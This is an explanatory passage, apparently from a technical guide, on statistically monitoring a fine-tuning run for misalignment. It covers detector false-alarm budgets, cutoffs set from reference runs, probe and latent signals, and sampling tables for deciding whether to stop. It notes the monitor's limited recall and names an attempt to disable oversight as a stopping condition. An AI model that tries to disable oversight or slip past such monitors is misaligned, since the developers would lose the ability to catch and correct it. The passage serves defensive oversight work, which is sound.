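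Running several detectors covers more kinds of harm, but they have to share the false-alarm budget. With a budget of 5% and five detectors, each can use 1%, and the combined false-alarm rate won't exceed 5% however their errors overlap. This makes each detector less sensitive. A shift of three standard errors in one detector would have a 91% chance of raising an alarm with the whole budget, but only 75% with a fifth of it. If the detectors mostly respond to the same things, the operator loses this sensitivity for little extra coverage. Combining their scores into one number before setting the cutoff wastes less of the budget when their errors overlap.

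### A training run with 100 checkpoints

The settings and readings in this example are illustrative, and the probabilities are calculated from them. A developer fine-tunes a model for 1,000 steps, saves a checkpoint every ten steps and will tolerate at most one misaligned answer in 1,000.

Before the run, the developer trains 19 reference models on harmless data with the same subjects and answer lengths, for the same number of steps. At every checkpoint, each model processes the same 400 prompts, and the developer records the average score of a dense probe for malice and the average pre-activation of the malicious-character latent. The developer divides each average's change since the start by its standard error and uses the larger result as the checkpoint's score.

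A cutoff that flags 1% of harmless checkpoints would give one false alarm per harmless run on average, so the developer bases the cutoff on whole runs instead. She sets it at 6.2, the highest score in any of the 19 reference runs. If the new run is also harmless and otherwise comparable, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of any false alarm in the new run is 5%.

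That 5% false alarm rate is an average over possible sets of reference runs. For this cutoff, the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 15%. More reference runs would lower that limit, but for a large model even 19 full-length runs may cost too much. The developer would then have to accept more false alarms or use shorter runs and monitor only the matching part of training.

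To test whether the monitor catches anything, the developer trains five more models on data containing a little bad advice. Even if all five set off the alarm, that result would be compatible with a true recall as low as 55%.

In the real run, the score rises from 2.0 at checkpoint 20 to 4.1 at checkpoint 30 and 6.8 at checkpoint 38, where it triggers the alarm. The rise comes from the latent's pre-activation, while its thresholded value is still zero. The developer reads the texts where the pre-activation is highest and inspects the data used since the score began to climb. Training can continue during this review because checkpoint 38 is saved, and going back to it would lose only the later steps.

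The developer then samples 3,000 answers from checkpoint 38 with the settings planned for deployment. The prompts cover many subjects, including those in the training data. The table shows how likely each result is for three possible rates of misaligned answers.

| Misaligned answers in 3,000 | If the rate is 1 in 10,000 | If it is 1 in 1,000 | If it is 1 in 200 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
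| 0 | 74% | 5% | under 0.1% | Continue, with closer checks |
| 1 to 6 | 26% | 92% | 1% | Sample 10,000 more |
| 7 or more | under 0.1% | 3% | 99% | Stop |

In the second round, the developer looks only at the 10,000 new answers, and continues the run if at most four are misaligned and stops it otherwise. A model at the tolerated limit of 1 in 1,000 would pass this round about 3% of the time, and one with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would almost always pass. The developer also stops the run if a single answer is very serious, such as an attempt to disable oversight, and doesn't resume until someone has read it and found the cause.

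Stopping means returning to a checkpoint from before the rise, removing the suspect data and training again with the same monitor. If the sample contains no misaligned answers, the rise in the internal signal still needs an explanation. The developer could save checkpoints more often, amplify the change in the model since the start of training, and apply the same amplification to a reference model as a control. If the new model misbehaves when amplified and the reference model doesn't, it would be sensible to pause and inspect the data, even though this test doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves without amplification.

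Sampling 3,000 answers at all 100 checkpoints would take 300,000 answers. With the monitor, only one harmless run in 20 raises an alarm, so first-round follow-up takes an average of 150 answers per harmless run. Some of the answers this saves should be used for scheduled tests, because the monitor can miss a problem and may give no lead time when it catches one. Four tests of 3,000 answers, at checkpoints 25, 50, 75 and 100, would take 12,000 answers and should go ahead even if the monitor raises no alarm.
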